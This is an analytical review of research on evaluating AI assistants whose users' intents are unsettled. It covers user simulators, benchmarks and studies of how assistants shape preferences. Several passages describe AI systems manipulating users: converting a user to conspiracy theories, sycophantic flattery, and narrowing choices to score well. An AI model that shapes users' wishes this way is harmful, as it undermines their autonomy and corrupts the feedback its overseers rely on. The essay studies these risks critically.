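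Misunderstanding what the user wanted explains only part of these losses. Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state the user's current intent at the end of each turn, and another model judged the statement correct 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. In a separate test on database queries, they gave GPT 5.5 a complete and correct statement of the current request at every turn. With switches, this raised its score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the user gave the task in one message.

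Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, had already argued that such losses come from a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, and not from a lack of ability. They used an earlier test by Laban and colleagues, in which the user hands over a complete task piece by piece. They split a model's performance into two factors:

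P(reply | conversation) = the sum, over possible intents, of P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

An assistant's performance depends on how well it works out the task from the conversation and how well it does the task once the task is clear. To separate these factors, Liu, Zhu and colleagues added a "mediator", a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with the original single-message versions of the same tasks.

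GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% when it got each task in one message and 48.5% when it got the task in pieces. (The four scores behind the first figure average 91.1%, so one of them may be a misprint.) The mediator raised its score to 72.6%, recovering a little over half of the loss. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

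This is good evidence that much of the loss comes from failing to put the request together. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also claim that larger models can't close the gap because the user has left out information the model needs, but their own experiment counts against this. A mediator can only assemble what the conversation contains, and its rules were general, such as collecting every number the user gave and ignoring the assistant's own speculation. When it succeeded, the information must already have been in the conversation. The claim does fit the essay writer at the first turn, who has not settled on a tone, but rewriting would not help in that case either.

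### Wishes taken from a finished work

Tack and colleagues' user always has an answer ready. Kim and colleagues simulated users who don't in DiscoverLLM, the paper that the essay writer's story comes from.

Each target starts with a finished work, which may be a story from an online writing forum, a news article or a drawing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the work's specific features, then generalizes them over several rounds, so that "a tabby cat" becomes "a cat" and then "a pet". It arranges the results into trees of wishes, with the most general wish at the root and more specific ones branching off. The average work produces about 27 wishes in five or six trees. The model then writes an opening request that mentions only some of the roots, for example by asking for a poem with an animal in it.

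At each turn, the simulated user has a set of discovered wishes, I(t). Let R(I(t)) be the undiscovered wishes one step more specific than those, and let φ(r, w) be 1 if the assistant's reply r engages with wish w and 0 if it doesn't. The update rule is

I(t+1) = I(t) plus every wish w in R(I(t)) for which φ(r, w) = 1

A reply engages with a wish if it asks about that wish specifically or contains a draft that satisfies it. For example, a user who so far wants only a pet will discover that they want a cat by reading a draft with a cat in it. Asking the open question "What type of pet?" achieves nothing, because the user doesn't know yet.

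Near misses move the user partway toward discovering a wish. Each undiscovered wish has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative in a reply adds 0.25 to a score. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6 and a reply offers a dog and a hamster. The score of 0.5 falls short, but it lowers the threshold to 0.1. If the next reply offers a parrot, its 0.25 exceeds the remaining 0.1, and "cat" moves from undiscovered to "emerging". The user can now hint at it, perhaps by asking for a smaller, more domestic animal. The threshold then resets, and once further near misses exceed it again, the user knows they want a cat.

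Gemini 3 Flash writes the user's messages. It may state discovered wishes outright and hint at emerging ones. If all the unmet wishes are undiscovered, it can write only that something feels wrong, which reasonably imitates a user saying "not sure, something different".

The main result is a discovery score. For each work, let N be the number of wishes the user discovered with a given assistant after five turns, N_all the number they discovered with every assistant in the comparison, and N_any the number they discovered with at least one. Then

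discovery score = (N − N_all) / (N_any − N_all)

averaged over all the works, with emerging wishes counting as half. If N is 9, N_all is 4 and N_any is 14, the score is 5/10, or 50%. Kim and colleagues chose this formula to leave out wishes that were trivially easy or out of reach. But it makes every score depend on the other assistants. If a new assistant joined the comparison and raised N_any to 24, the first assistant's score would fall to 25% without any change in what it did. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that users discovered 45% of what they wanted.

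### What the training achieved, in simulation and with people

Kim and colleagues used the simulator to train two small language models, rewarding replies that led to discoveries. On fiction, Qwen3-8B's discovery score was 35.2% with no special instructions, 39.0% when a prompt told it to help users discover what they wanted, and 45.2% after the fullest training. The share of the most specific wishes that the finished story satisfied rose less, from 30.4% to 33.7%. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not improve on news articles.

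The prompt lowered Llama's score on drawings from 45.6% to 40.0%, mainly because Llama responded by asking questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Qwen offered concrete options instead and did better. The trained Llama kept its advantage over the untrained versions when other models played the user, and when Kim and colleagues tripled the effect of near misses.

Seventy-five people then wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with the untrained Qwen, the prompted one or a trained one. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If each group had 25 people, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model led the untrained one by one person. But its users reached high ratings earlier, by the third turn, and spent less time on the task. Some of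 them felt it had "anticipated what I was thinking". One complained that it had removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it.

Kim and colleagues also used these conversations to check how often real users change their minds, which their simulated users never do because the update rule only adds wishes. A model flagged conversations in which the user seemed to have changed their mind, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They confirmed a reversal in 4 of the 75 conversations (5.3%); one user, for example, asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. In another 11, the user went back and forth between aspects of the work, which the simulator doesn't allow for either.

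With so few conversations, the true rate of reversals could plausibly be from 1.5% to 13%. The count also misses any reversal the model failed to flag or the user never put into words. Still, the assumption seems reasonable for writing tasks that take about 15 minutes. People who spend weeks on a wedding speech may well reverse themselves more often.

### Earlier wishes defined by the ending

Both benchmarks fix the user's final intent first and define what the user wanted earlier by reference to it. In Tack and colleagues' reveals, the diner was vegan before saying so. In DiscoverLLM, the tabby cat in the tree is already part of the user's intent before the user types anything. A simulated user therefore can't end up wanting something that the builders hadn't written down.

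Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how users discover preferences, not how users construct them. The assistant can reveal only what the user is already disposed to like. A simulated essay writer who reads a version written as a letter to a lost friend will therefore never come to want a letter, unless the tree was built from an essay that was itself a letter.

Another problem with deriving wishes from a finished work is that some of its features didn't matter to anyone. The author may have made the cat a tabby because it had to be something. In the tree, "tabby" becomes a condition, and a draft with a black cat fails it. The simulator treats an arbitrary detail as a preference waiting to be discovered. Kim and colleagues had 38 crowd workers check the trees, and the workers judged that 86% of the sampled pairs of linked wishes concerned the same aspect of the work. This tested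 how well the model organized the features, but nobody asked whether a person would want them.

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel assistants, comes closer to including wishes that form midway through a conversation. It has "triggered" preferences, which don't exist at the start. For instance, a shopper starts to want carbon-fibre plates in their running shoes only when the assistant mentions a pair that has them. The paper compares *ACCORD* with six earlier benchmarks, none of which includes such preferences.

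Yet *ACCORD* also starts from the answer. For shopping, it picks a product at random and invents a customer who would want it. For travel, a model writes each triggered preference so that the correct booking satisfies it and the three closest alternatives don't. Compromises also lead to the chosen product. A customer who can't have strawberry protein powder settles for vanilla, the flavour picked at the start. A real shopper who learns about carbon-fibre plates might buy a different shoe or decide to wait. The best of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in less than 30% of the scenarios, all of which had a right answer chosen in advance.

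| | Tack and colleagues | DiscoverLLM | *ACCORD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the ending | An existing test question | A finished story, article or drawing | A chosen product or booking |
| What the assistant's replies can change | Nothing about what the user wants | Which wishes the user discovers, and when | Whether a triggered preference appears |
| What counts towards the score | The last answer | Wishes discovered, and wishes the final work satisfies | Preferences the purchase or booking satisfies |

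Tack and colleagues' design is a good test of whether an assistant keeps up with changes that the user states. Every assistant faces the same changes and is scored against the same answer key, so the target is independent of the system under evaluation. However, the users are never undecided, so the design doesn't penalize an assistant that always assumes its users know what they want. It also doesn't penalize an assistant that handles every earlier request badly but gets the last one right.

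Unlike most benchmarks, DiscoverLLM tests whether an assistant offers a vague user options to react to. An assistant that keeps polishing one draft, or keeps asking questions the user can't answer, will score badly, and probably should. But the score doesn't measure whether the wishes the assistant brought out were good for the user, or whether the user would have been happier with something outside the tree. IPQA infers what mattered to people from the answers they accepted, so it also uses the end of a search to determine what the user wanted at the start.

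### Replacing a simulated customer with 451 people

All of this assumes that simulated users behave enough like people for the scores to carry over to real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which an assistant handles customer service for an airline or a shop. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction. The assistant must obey company policy while looking up and changing records. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

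The researchers replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who worked through the same 165 tasks with the same assistant, three people to a task. They compared the results with those of 31 simulators, using an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four scores cover the customer's behaviour: style, how much information they give, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. The other two measure how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's, and how closely the assistant's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people.

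Each behavioural score compares the rate M at which a simulator does something with the rate H at which people do it, using the formula 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's contained a polite expression, which gives a score of 48 out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall index of 76.0. Comparing groups of people with each other in the same way gave an index of 92.7.

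The simulators were mostly too helpful. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, simulating the user, replied in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, and the person took eight. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulators. Telling a simulator to be more hesitant, gradual and irritable didn't fix this. In a small trial with GPT-5-mini, these instructions lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

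People also disagreed with the database check. They judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed. The people could be wrong, since a customer can't see whether a refund went through. But the check could also be wrong, since it may reject a solution the customer would have gladly accepted, and other researchers have found errors in τ-bench's tasks.

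However, the 451 people were playing customers, each following an instruction such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. They could hesitate over how to phrase the request, but not over where to go. Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from pursuing a real need. The 92.7 therefore measures how closely people resemble each other when someone else has already decided what they want. The study included no one who was still making up their mind, so we don't know how well any of the 31 simulators would imitate such people.

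Some simulators don't even stick to the wishes they are given. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user broke its own instructions in nearly a quarter of the conversations that a benchmark counted as successes. Others react too little to the assistant to be good substitutes for users whose intent forms in response to it. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), whether the assistant challenged or endorsed a user's stated position affected how often real users pushed back much more than it affected how often the main GPT simulator did. That simulator tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

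### Measures that miss the wrong goal

A high realism score wouldn't guarantee that a simulated user has the right goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, such as changing their goal, removing their constraints or telling them to approve broken work. They checked whether existing measures gave the sabotaged users lower scores. The measures adapted from the 451-person study detected none of the ten faults, and those from three other studies detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, although they designed it with these gaps in mind.

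This means a future simulator could raise its index from 76 to 92 by sounding more like a customer while pursuing the wrong goal. But it doesn't overturn the finding that the index was built to show, which is that simulators behave differently from people.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also had better material than most benchmarks use, with 351 real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on their own projects, such as apps, games and designs. To test a new agent, they have a simulated user replay a session with it. They point out that this user can't follow the original session turn by turn, because the new agent may produce something different. They therefore give the simulated user a profile of the original person's goal, constraints and preferences.

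But they build the profile from the whole session, including the final files. If someone decided halfway through that their app should have a dark background, the simulated version of them may want one from the first message. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues do treat it as a fault if a simulated user states requirements too early, but this only controls when the user mentions a requirement, not when they form it.

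### Customers spending their own money

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) makes the same objection to assigned goals. Someone told to buy a flight never really decides against it, so conversations with role-players can't show whether simulators imitate people's decisions. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents seeking a match for their adult children through a Chinese matchmaking service. The parent paid in 793 of them.

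Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point, along with the parent's demographic details, and had it write the parent's next message. In one case, the parent had written "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?" Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. On average, the simulated messages were 0.09 of a stage too keen for parents who went on to pay and 0.40 too keen for those who didn't. For parents who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones.

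The errors were largest after a sales pitch. Real parents were considering a purchase in 45% of their replies to a pitch, and simulated parents in 75%. A sales agent tuned on these simulators would pitch too often.

Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient left non-buyers 0.10 too keen and buyers 0.19 not keen enough. The gap between the two groups' errors barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the instruction only shifted the error from one group to the other, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

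That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the parents say they are busy (stage 0) and never pay, while the other half ask about the price, seriously consider buying (stage 3), and later pay. A simulator that reproduced this mix exactly would average 1.5 for every parent, which is 1.5 stages too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers. Chen's measure would count this as a failure of the simulator, when all it lacked was information the parents hadn't revealed.

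The average error over all parents is a fairer test. With the two groups weighted by their real sizes, the original simulator made parents about 0.31 of a stage too keen, and the version with the extra instruction made them about 0.02 too keen. Adding a sentence or two to the prompt may therefore have fixed most of the error, on average and in this one setting. All these figures rely on a model's interpretation of short messages, and no person checked those interpretations.

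Unlike the role-players, these parents were making up their own minds. But a payment record shows only whether they bought the service, and a parent who paid may still not have known what kind of match they wanted.

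## What if the assistant shapes the intent it is scored on?

Scoring a sales agent on payments rewards it for finding parents who want the service, but also for persuading parents who don't. An evaluator who labels a user's intent when the user accepts the output creates a similar incentive for a writing assistant. The assistant can score well by meeting the user's existing wishes or by changing them to match its output. DiscoverLLM leaves out the second possibility by assuming that assistants only uncover wishes.

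### An assistant with two tones

Suppose an assistant writes well in only two tones, wry and openly emotional. When the essay writer says the formal first draft isn't right, the assistant offers one opening in each tone and asks which is closer. The writer picks the wry one, asks for two small changes and accepts the result. If the evaluator then asks what tone the writer wanted, the writer sincerely says "wry", though they never saw a restrained version.

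Suppose 100 undecided writers use this assistant and 92 accept an essay. Another 100 use a second assistant, which shows them openings in five tones, including a restrained one. Forty of these writers settle on restraint, which is hard to do well, and 12 of the 40 leave dissatisfied because they can see how far the essay falls short. The other 88 writers accept, so the second assistant scores lower than the first. If the two groups are alike, about 40 of the first assistant's users would also have settled on restraint if they had seen it, and the first assistant scores higher because it never showed them that option.

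The first assistant may not be trying to manipulate anyone and may only be able to come up with a narrow range of options. But a developer who trains assistants on this score will still reward them for offering narrow choices.

### Preferences that the system's actions can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system repeatedly takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Their version replaces the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ. Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they judge a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. The model also has a rule for what happens next:

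T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′

The system's action can therefore change the person who judges it.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy content. Conspiracist Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to the content. The table totals his points over three steps, starting with natural Bob.

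| Whose preferences score each step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's at that step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Leaving Bob alone scores higher only under his initial preferences. Under his current preferences, converting him scores higher from the third step onwards, once his later approval outweighs his first objection. Under his final preferences, converting him scores higher even with a single step, by 100 to 10. An evaluator who labels intent at acceptance is in the bottom row. Carroll and colleagues see a similar pattern in how chatbots are usually trained on human feedback, because people compare replies after reading them.

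Scoring an assistant on the user's initial preferences has its own problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, it rewards the assistant for keeping him one, even if he later comes to his senses. It can also reward changing someone for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he starts.

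Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose preferences count and in what the system may do:

| Notion | Who judges each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores objections from their earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
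| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with the system barred from altering how they change | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with the system looking only one step ahead | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
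| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | The designer has to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion on the list either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. The paper's examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would.

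### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs, that the user was handing over value judgements to the assistant, and that the user was handing over actions that ought to express their values, such as writing a break-up message. The researchers call these forms of "disempowerment potential", and they measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user's values are.

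Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe case of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

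The researchers also found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the assistant drafted or coached them on, often to partners or family, and many regretted it immediately. Typical remarks were "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

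Sharma and colleagues also looked at how users rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values got a thumbs up much less often than average.

These were different conversations, and nobody rated the same one before and after acting on it, so the ratings don't show that people approve of such help at first and regret it later. The model also used regret as one of the signs for finding the second group, which partly explains the low ratings there. The finding about beliefs doesn't have this problem. Users who had apparently come to believe something false because of the assistant still gave a thumbs up more often than average, and in the conversations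 that the researchers summarised, most of these users went on believing it. An evaluator who relied on approval would have counted many of these conversations as successes.

These rates are weak evidence of how often assistants shape ordinary intents. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. Steering someone towards a wry essay wouldn't count unless, for instance, the essay made light of a friendship that mattered to them. Milder influence could be far more common than 1 in 1,300.

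The study also tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would like them and so helps to train assistants. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a decision, and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies. The share of disempowering replies stayed about the same, so the preference model didn't strongly favour such replies or filter them out.

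### Agreeable advice that narrowed differences

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the common worry that sycophantic assistants, which flatter users and side with them, push people further in the direction they already lean. Each of 1,510 US adults did 10 of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market or saying what they would pay for two bags of coffee. They first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes, and everyone then made a final choice.

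Most of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised (62%) supported people's leanings, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations were supportive and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 249 researchers who predicted the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, 82% expected it to widen the gap.

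People also didn't prefer the extra flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chats and discounted the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. People who used AI at least weekly, and so were probably familiar with its habits, also converged more than those who didn't.

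The results are good evidence against a simple version of the worry, at least for short chats about tasks like these. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm on questions closer to people's identity. But the results also show that a chat of about three minutes changes what people choose, so a label taken at acceptance would differ from one taken beforehand.

Convergence isn't always a good sign, either. The two-tone assistant would also bring its users closer together, because they would all end up with one of two kinds of essay. Where a task has a correct answer, the gain in accuracy suggests that people were learning. A question like how much to give a stranger has no correct answer, so that evidence isn't available. People felt surer of their choices on such tasks after a chat, but they might feel just as sure if the chatbot had talked them into its usual view.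 The experiment also required everyone to pick a direction at the start, so it can't show what happens to people who have none.

### Whose wishes should the assistant serve?

Christiano defines an intent-aligned assistant as one that is trying to do what its user wants. If the assistant can change what the user wants, we need to specify which version of the user the definition refers to.

One option is to serve the user's present wishes, which respects their right to decide for themselves. But those wishes change during the conversation, and by the third turn the essay writer's wish for a wry tone is partly the assistant's doing. Holding the assistant to the wishes of the first turn avoids this, but it brings back the problem of lock-in. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later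 asks it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to override either her earlier wish or her later one.

The assistant could instead serve the user's informed wishes, meaning what the user would want if they knew all the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. For the essay, this might be the tone the writer would choose after seeing every alternative, so the two-tone assistant would no longer pass automatically. But nobody can collect such a label. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can't reach that ideal state, which one philosopher took to require omniscience, and that researchers have no dependable way to infer informed wishes from the biased answers people give. There may not even be a single informed wish. If people construct their preferences as they go, a writer who saw the same tones in a different order might want a different one.

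Later endorsement is easier to observe. By this standard, the assistant did well if the user still stands by the result after living with it. The break-up message that someone regrets the next morning would fail this test. But the assistant's influence may also produce the endorsement, as it does with conspiracist Bob, who is glad that the system converted him. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who kept their false beliefs are a real example. Memory makes this problem worse, because people whose opinions have shifted tend to remember having always held the new one.

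In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the deciding standard for an assistant. They think it should instead follow norms suited to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Medicine has norms like this. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have great power over their patients' choices, and that the profession responds with ethical training and a commitment to patients' autonomy. A norm for writing assistants might be to admit when they can't do a style well. The main objection is that norms are standards for the assistant's behavior and can leave open which result was right. An assistant could follow every norm and still produce an essay the writer dislikes. People would also have to agree on the norms, and the more the norms specify what users ought to want, the less room users have to decide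 for themselves. Sharma and colleagues oppose training assistants to embody predetermined "good" values, because they think each person has to discover their own.

I think their objection to relying on present wishes is weaker than it first appears. At the first turn, the essay writer has no wish about tone, but they probably want to settle on one by finding what suits the story. The two-tone assistant serves that wish badly from the start, whatever the writer says at the end. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can't directly represent wishes about how one's own preferences should change. Some users have no such wishes, though, and few will state them.

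### Good advice changes what people want

A defender of the two-tone assistant could reply that every good editor changes what writers want. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the whole point of a system, as with a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has started, she is glad of the nudge and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

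The numbers in Diana's case are the same as in Bob's. Tired Diana objects as strongly as natural Bob, and energised Diana approves as strongly as conspiracist Bob. Yet many people would accept the nudge and condemn the conspiracy theories. If they are right, no formula based only on the numbers can distinguish good influence from bad, because it would give the same result for both cases.

So a test of legitimate influence needs more information, or has to be very cautious. The ParetoUD notion is a cautious test. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that the person in state θ expects from the system's behaviour π. The behaviour passes if

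EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every state θ that the person could reach

Among the behaviours that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making another version worse off. The test rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, since tired Diana objects. In the essay example, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. A writer who would otherwise have given up may be better off by any standard with a wry essay, but one who would have written a good restrained essay alone may not be.

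Sharma and colleagues offer a test that does separate the two cases. They count influence as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Behaving differently, losing a skill or deferring to someone else is not enough by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Bob ends up with false beliefs, while Diana, as far as the story goes, does not. This seems to me the better test, although it requires knowing the person's values, which is why the study could measure only the potential for disempowerment.

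It also suggests that asking "wry or emotional?" is a problem because the question can leave the writer believing that these are the only sensible choices. An evaluator could correct that belief by telling the writer that the assistant writes well in only two tones, then asking whether they want to see others. If the writer looks at a few alternatives and still prefers the wry essay, there is some reason to treat the preference as their own. The check isn't perfect, since after an hour of polishing they may be attached to the essay they have.

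### Who contributed what

All these tests are easier to apply if the evaluator knows which parts of an intent came from the user and which from the assistant. In the 198 papers that Ram and colleagues reviewed, the user and the system shaped the intent jointly more often than either did alone. The system contributed by offering options, raising considerations the user hadn't thought of, or settling details the user never mentioned. Most systems then discard the record of who contributed what. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks whether the user or the system supplied each part of the intent as it takes shape.

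Ram and colleagues warn that without such a record, users may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. Asking them afterwards wouldn't reveal the mistake.

For the two-tone assistant, a record might look like this:

| Condition | Where it first appeared | What the writer did |
|---|---|---|
| About a hard lesson | The writer's request | Stated it |
| Mentions the unpaid loan | The writer's second message | Stated it |
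| Wry tone | The assistant's reply, as one of two options | Picked it |
| Ends on a joke | The assistant's draft, without being asked | Left it in |

An evaluator who saw only the final essay and the writer's approval would probably treat all four conditions as equally part of the intent. With the record, they can see that the writer preferred a wry tone to an openly emotional one and may never have thought about the joke. In almost all the papers, the systems treat a tentative preference and a firm commitment alike, so even a record of who suggested the joke may not show whether the writer would mind losing it.

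A record shows where a condition first appeared in the conversation, which isn't always where the wish came from. A writer who asks for restraint in their own words may be reacting to an overly emotional draft, and a suggestion from the assistant may express something the writer already wanted.

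## What can be scored when the target is incomplete?

Suppose an evaluator compares two writing assistants. (The example and its numbers are invented.) Assistant A writes a full essay at once, while assistant B first offers a few short openings to choose from. The evaluator then works out what share of the writers' requirements the finished essays meet, using labels from three different times:

| Label time | Assistant A | Assistant B |
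|---|---|---|
| At the request | 90% | 80% |
| At acceptance | 70% | 85% |
| A week later | 65% | 60% |

When writers first make a request, they have few requirements beyond a topic and a length, and A meets slightly more of them than B. By the time they accept the text, they have also settled on a tone, which B helped them choose, and B is ahead. A week later, some of B's users think that tone reveals too much, and A is ahead again.

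The ranking changes twice, although the essays stay the same. Averaging the rows doesn't separate the assistants, because both average exactly 75%. A benchmark that reports only one of these rows has to state its label time, or readers can't tell what the winner was better at. Even then, some conditions remain missing because writers haven't settled them yet, and evaluators can handle those in several ways.

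### Scoring only the settled conditions

The simplest approach is to score each draft only against what the user had settled when the assistant wrote it. The assistant's first draft for the essay writer would have to be personal and about a hard lesson. This takes little work, and it holds every assistant to the same conditions at the first turn. But two assistants could both score 100% even if one of them wrote in a tone the writer hated.

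Results can depend heavily on whether an evaluator scores only task completion or also compliance. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When the gaps concerned constraints, completion was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but compliance was 73.0 points lower.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed details from research questions and scored the answers against the complete originals. One question was about using nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, one agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its answer may have been reasonable for the question it received.

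Wen and colleagues studied the logs of three junior researchers to choose realistic details to remove. The researchers had kept rewriting their questions until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information missing from the first. Wen and colleagues treat this as information the researchers had omitted, but the researchers had read at least one answer before rewriting, so they may have decided on some of the details only then.

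An evaluator who scores only settled conditions has to tell them from unsettled ones. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) suggests a test through an invented example. A manager asks a colleague to "look into the Henderson account", and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this isn't what was needed but can't say what was, then asks for a call to the client, and finally for a short summary for a meeting. The paper concludes from the changing requests and the manager's inability to answer when asked that the intent was unsettled at the start. The changing requests are the better evidence, since people who know what they want may also be unable to describe it.

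### Scoring against several possible intents

An evaluator can instead list several things the user might want and score the output against each. *BloomIntent* (Choi, Kim et al., 2025) automates this for search engines. For a query like "Hawaii honeymoon", a language model invents up to ten kinds of searcher, based on traits found in real search logs, and writes 100 longer versions of the query, half of them with these searchers in mind. Models then turn the longer queries into explicit intents, such as checking for honeymoon promotions, and judge whether the search results page satisfies each one.

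Human evaluators considered 18.9 of every 20 intents realistic, compared with 12.9 for a simpler prompt. The model's scoring was less reliable. It agreed with trained search evaluators 72.1% of the time on whether a page satisfied an intent (kappa 0.445), and it passed about 36% of the pages they failed.

*Understanding the User* (Anand, V and Leonhardt, 2024) relied more on people. Its dataset has 24 queries, 69 intents and 2,655 labels. GPT-4 proposed intents for each query after reading passages that earlier assessors had judged relevant. The researchers selected among these, and 16 annotators then marked which intents each passage satisfied. Annotators could also add intents, which raised the total from 69 to 171. The researchers then merged and pruned the list back to 69. The number of intents behind a query evidently depends on how finely people divide them.

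A passage scores 2 for an intent if all its annotators marked it as a match, 1 if only some did and 0 if none did. These grades partly measure agreement, so a passage that everyone thinks barely satisfies an intent will score higher than one that most annotators think is ideal but a single annotator rejects.

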